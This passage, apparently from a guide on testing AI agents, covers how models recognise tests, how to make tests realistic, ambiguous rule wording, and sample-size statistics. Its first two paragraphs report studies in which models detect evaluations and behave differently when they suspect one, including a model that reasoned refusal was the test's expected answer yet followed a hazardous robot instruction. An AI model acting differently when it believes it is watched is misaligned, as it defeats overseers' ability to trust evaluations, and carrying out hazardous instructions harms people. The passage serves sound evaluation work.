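An agent may also behave better because it suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on what models notice, because a model may not consider whether it is seeing a test unless asked.

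*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, searched models' visible reasoning on hazardous tasks for suspicions that they were being tested. These suspicions appeared in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of runs in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of them, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs. The tasks might explain the difference, since some may look both more artificial and more dangerous. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test but still followed the hazardous instruction.

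A request at 23:59 on New Year's Eve looks like a test. The tester can instead use a rule that starts at 09:00 on an ordinary Wednesday, mix the test requests with routine ones, and give the customers realistic histories. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. The company can also run a small trial in a test account when a real rule takes effect, so that every clock is right without simulation.

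### Unclear rules and small samples

A notice that the fee rises "for cancellations from 1 January" might refer to the date of the request or the date the subscription ends. An agent that picks the second meaning hasn't necessarily made a timing error. Two people who didn't write the test should work out the correct fees separately, and the tester should rewrite any notice on which they disagree. Bae warns that grading against the author's own reading of a rule can make a system look better than it is. Deliberately unclear notices belong in a separate group, where the correct action is to ask for clarification.

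Small samples make rare errors easy to miss. If an agent makes no premature charges in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of premature charges still extends to 16%. The upper limit falls to 4% after 100 runs with no premature charges, and to about 1% after 300.

Repeating one customer's request many times adds less information than using new customers. If the tester runs each of several customers $m$ times, for $n$ runs in total, and the results for the same customer have a correlation of $\rho$, the runs are worth about

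$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten customers with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 18 runs, not 100.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent is consistent. Gupta reports how often an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. An agent that charges the right fee 95% of the time would charge it correctly on ten independent requests in a row only 60% of the time.

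With 140 combinations and ten runs in each, a few combinations will look bad by chance. The tester should therefore choose the main comparisons, such as the premature and late rates for the adopted rule, before seeing any results. If the other comparisons show anything unexpected, the tester should check it with a fresh set of customers. To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same customers and count the cases where only one is right.
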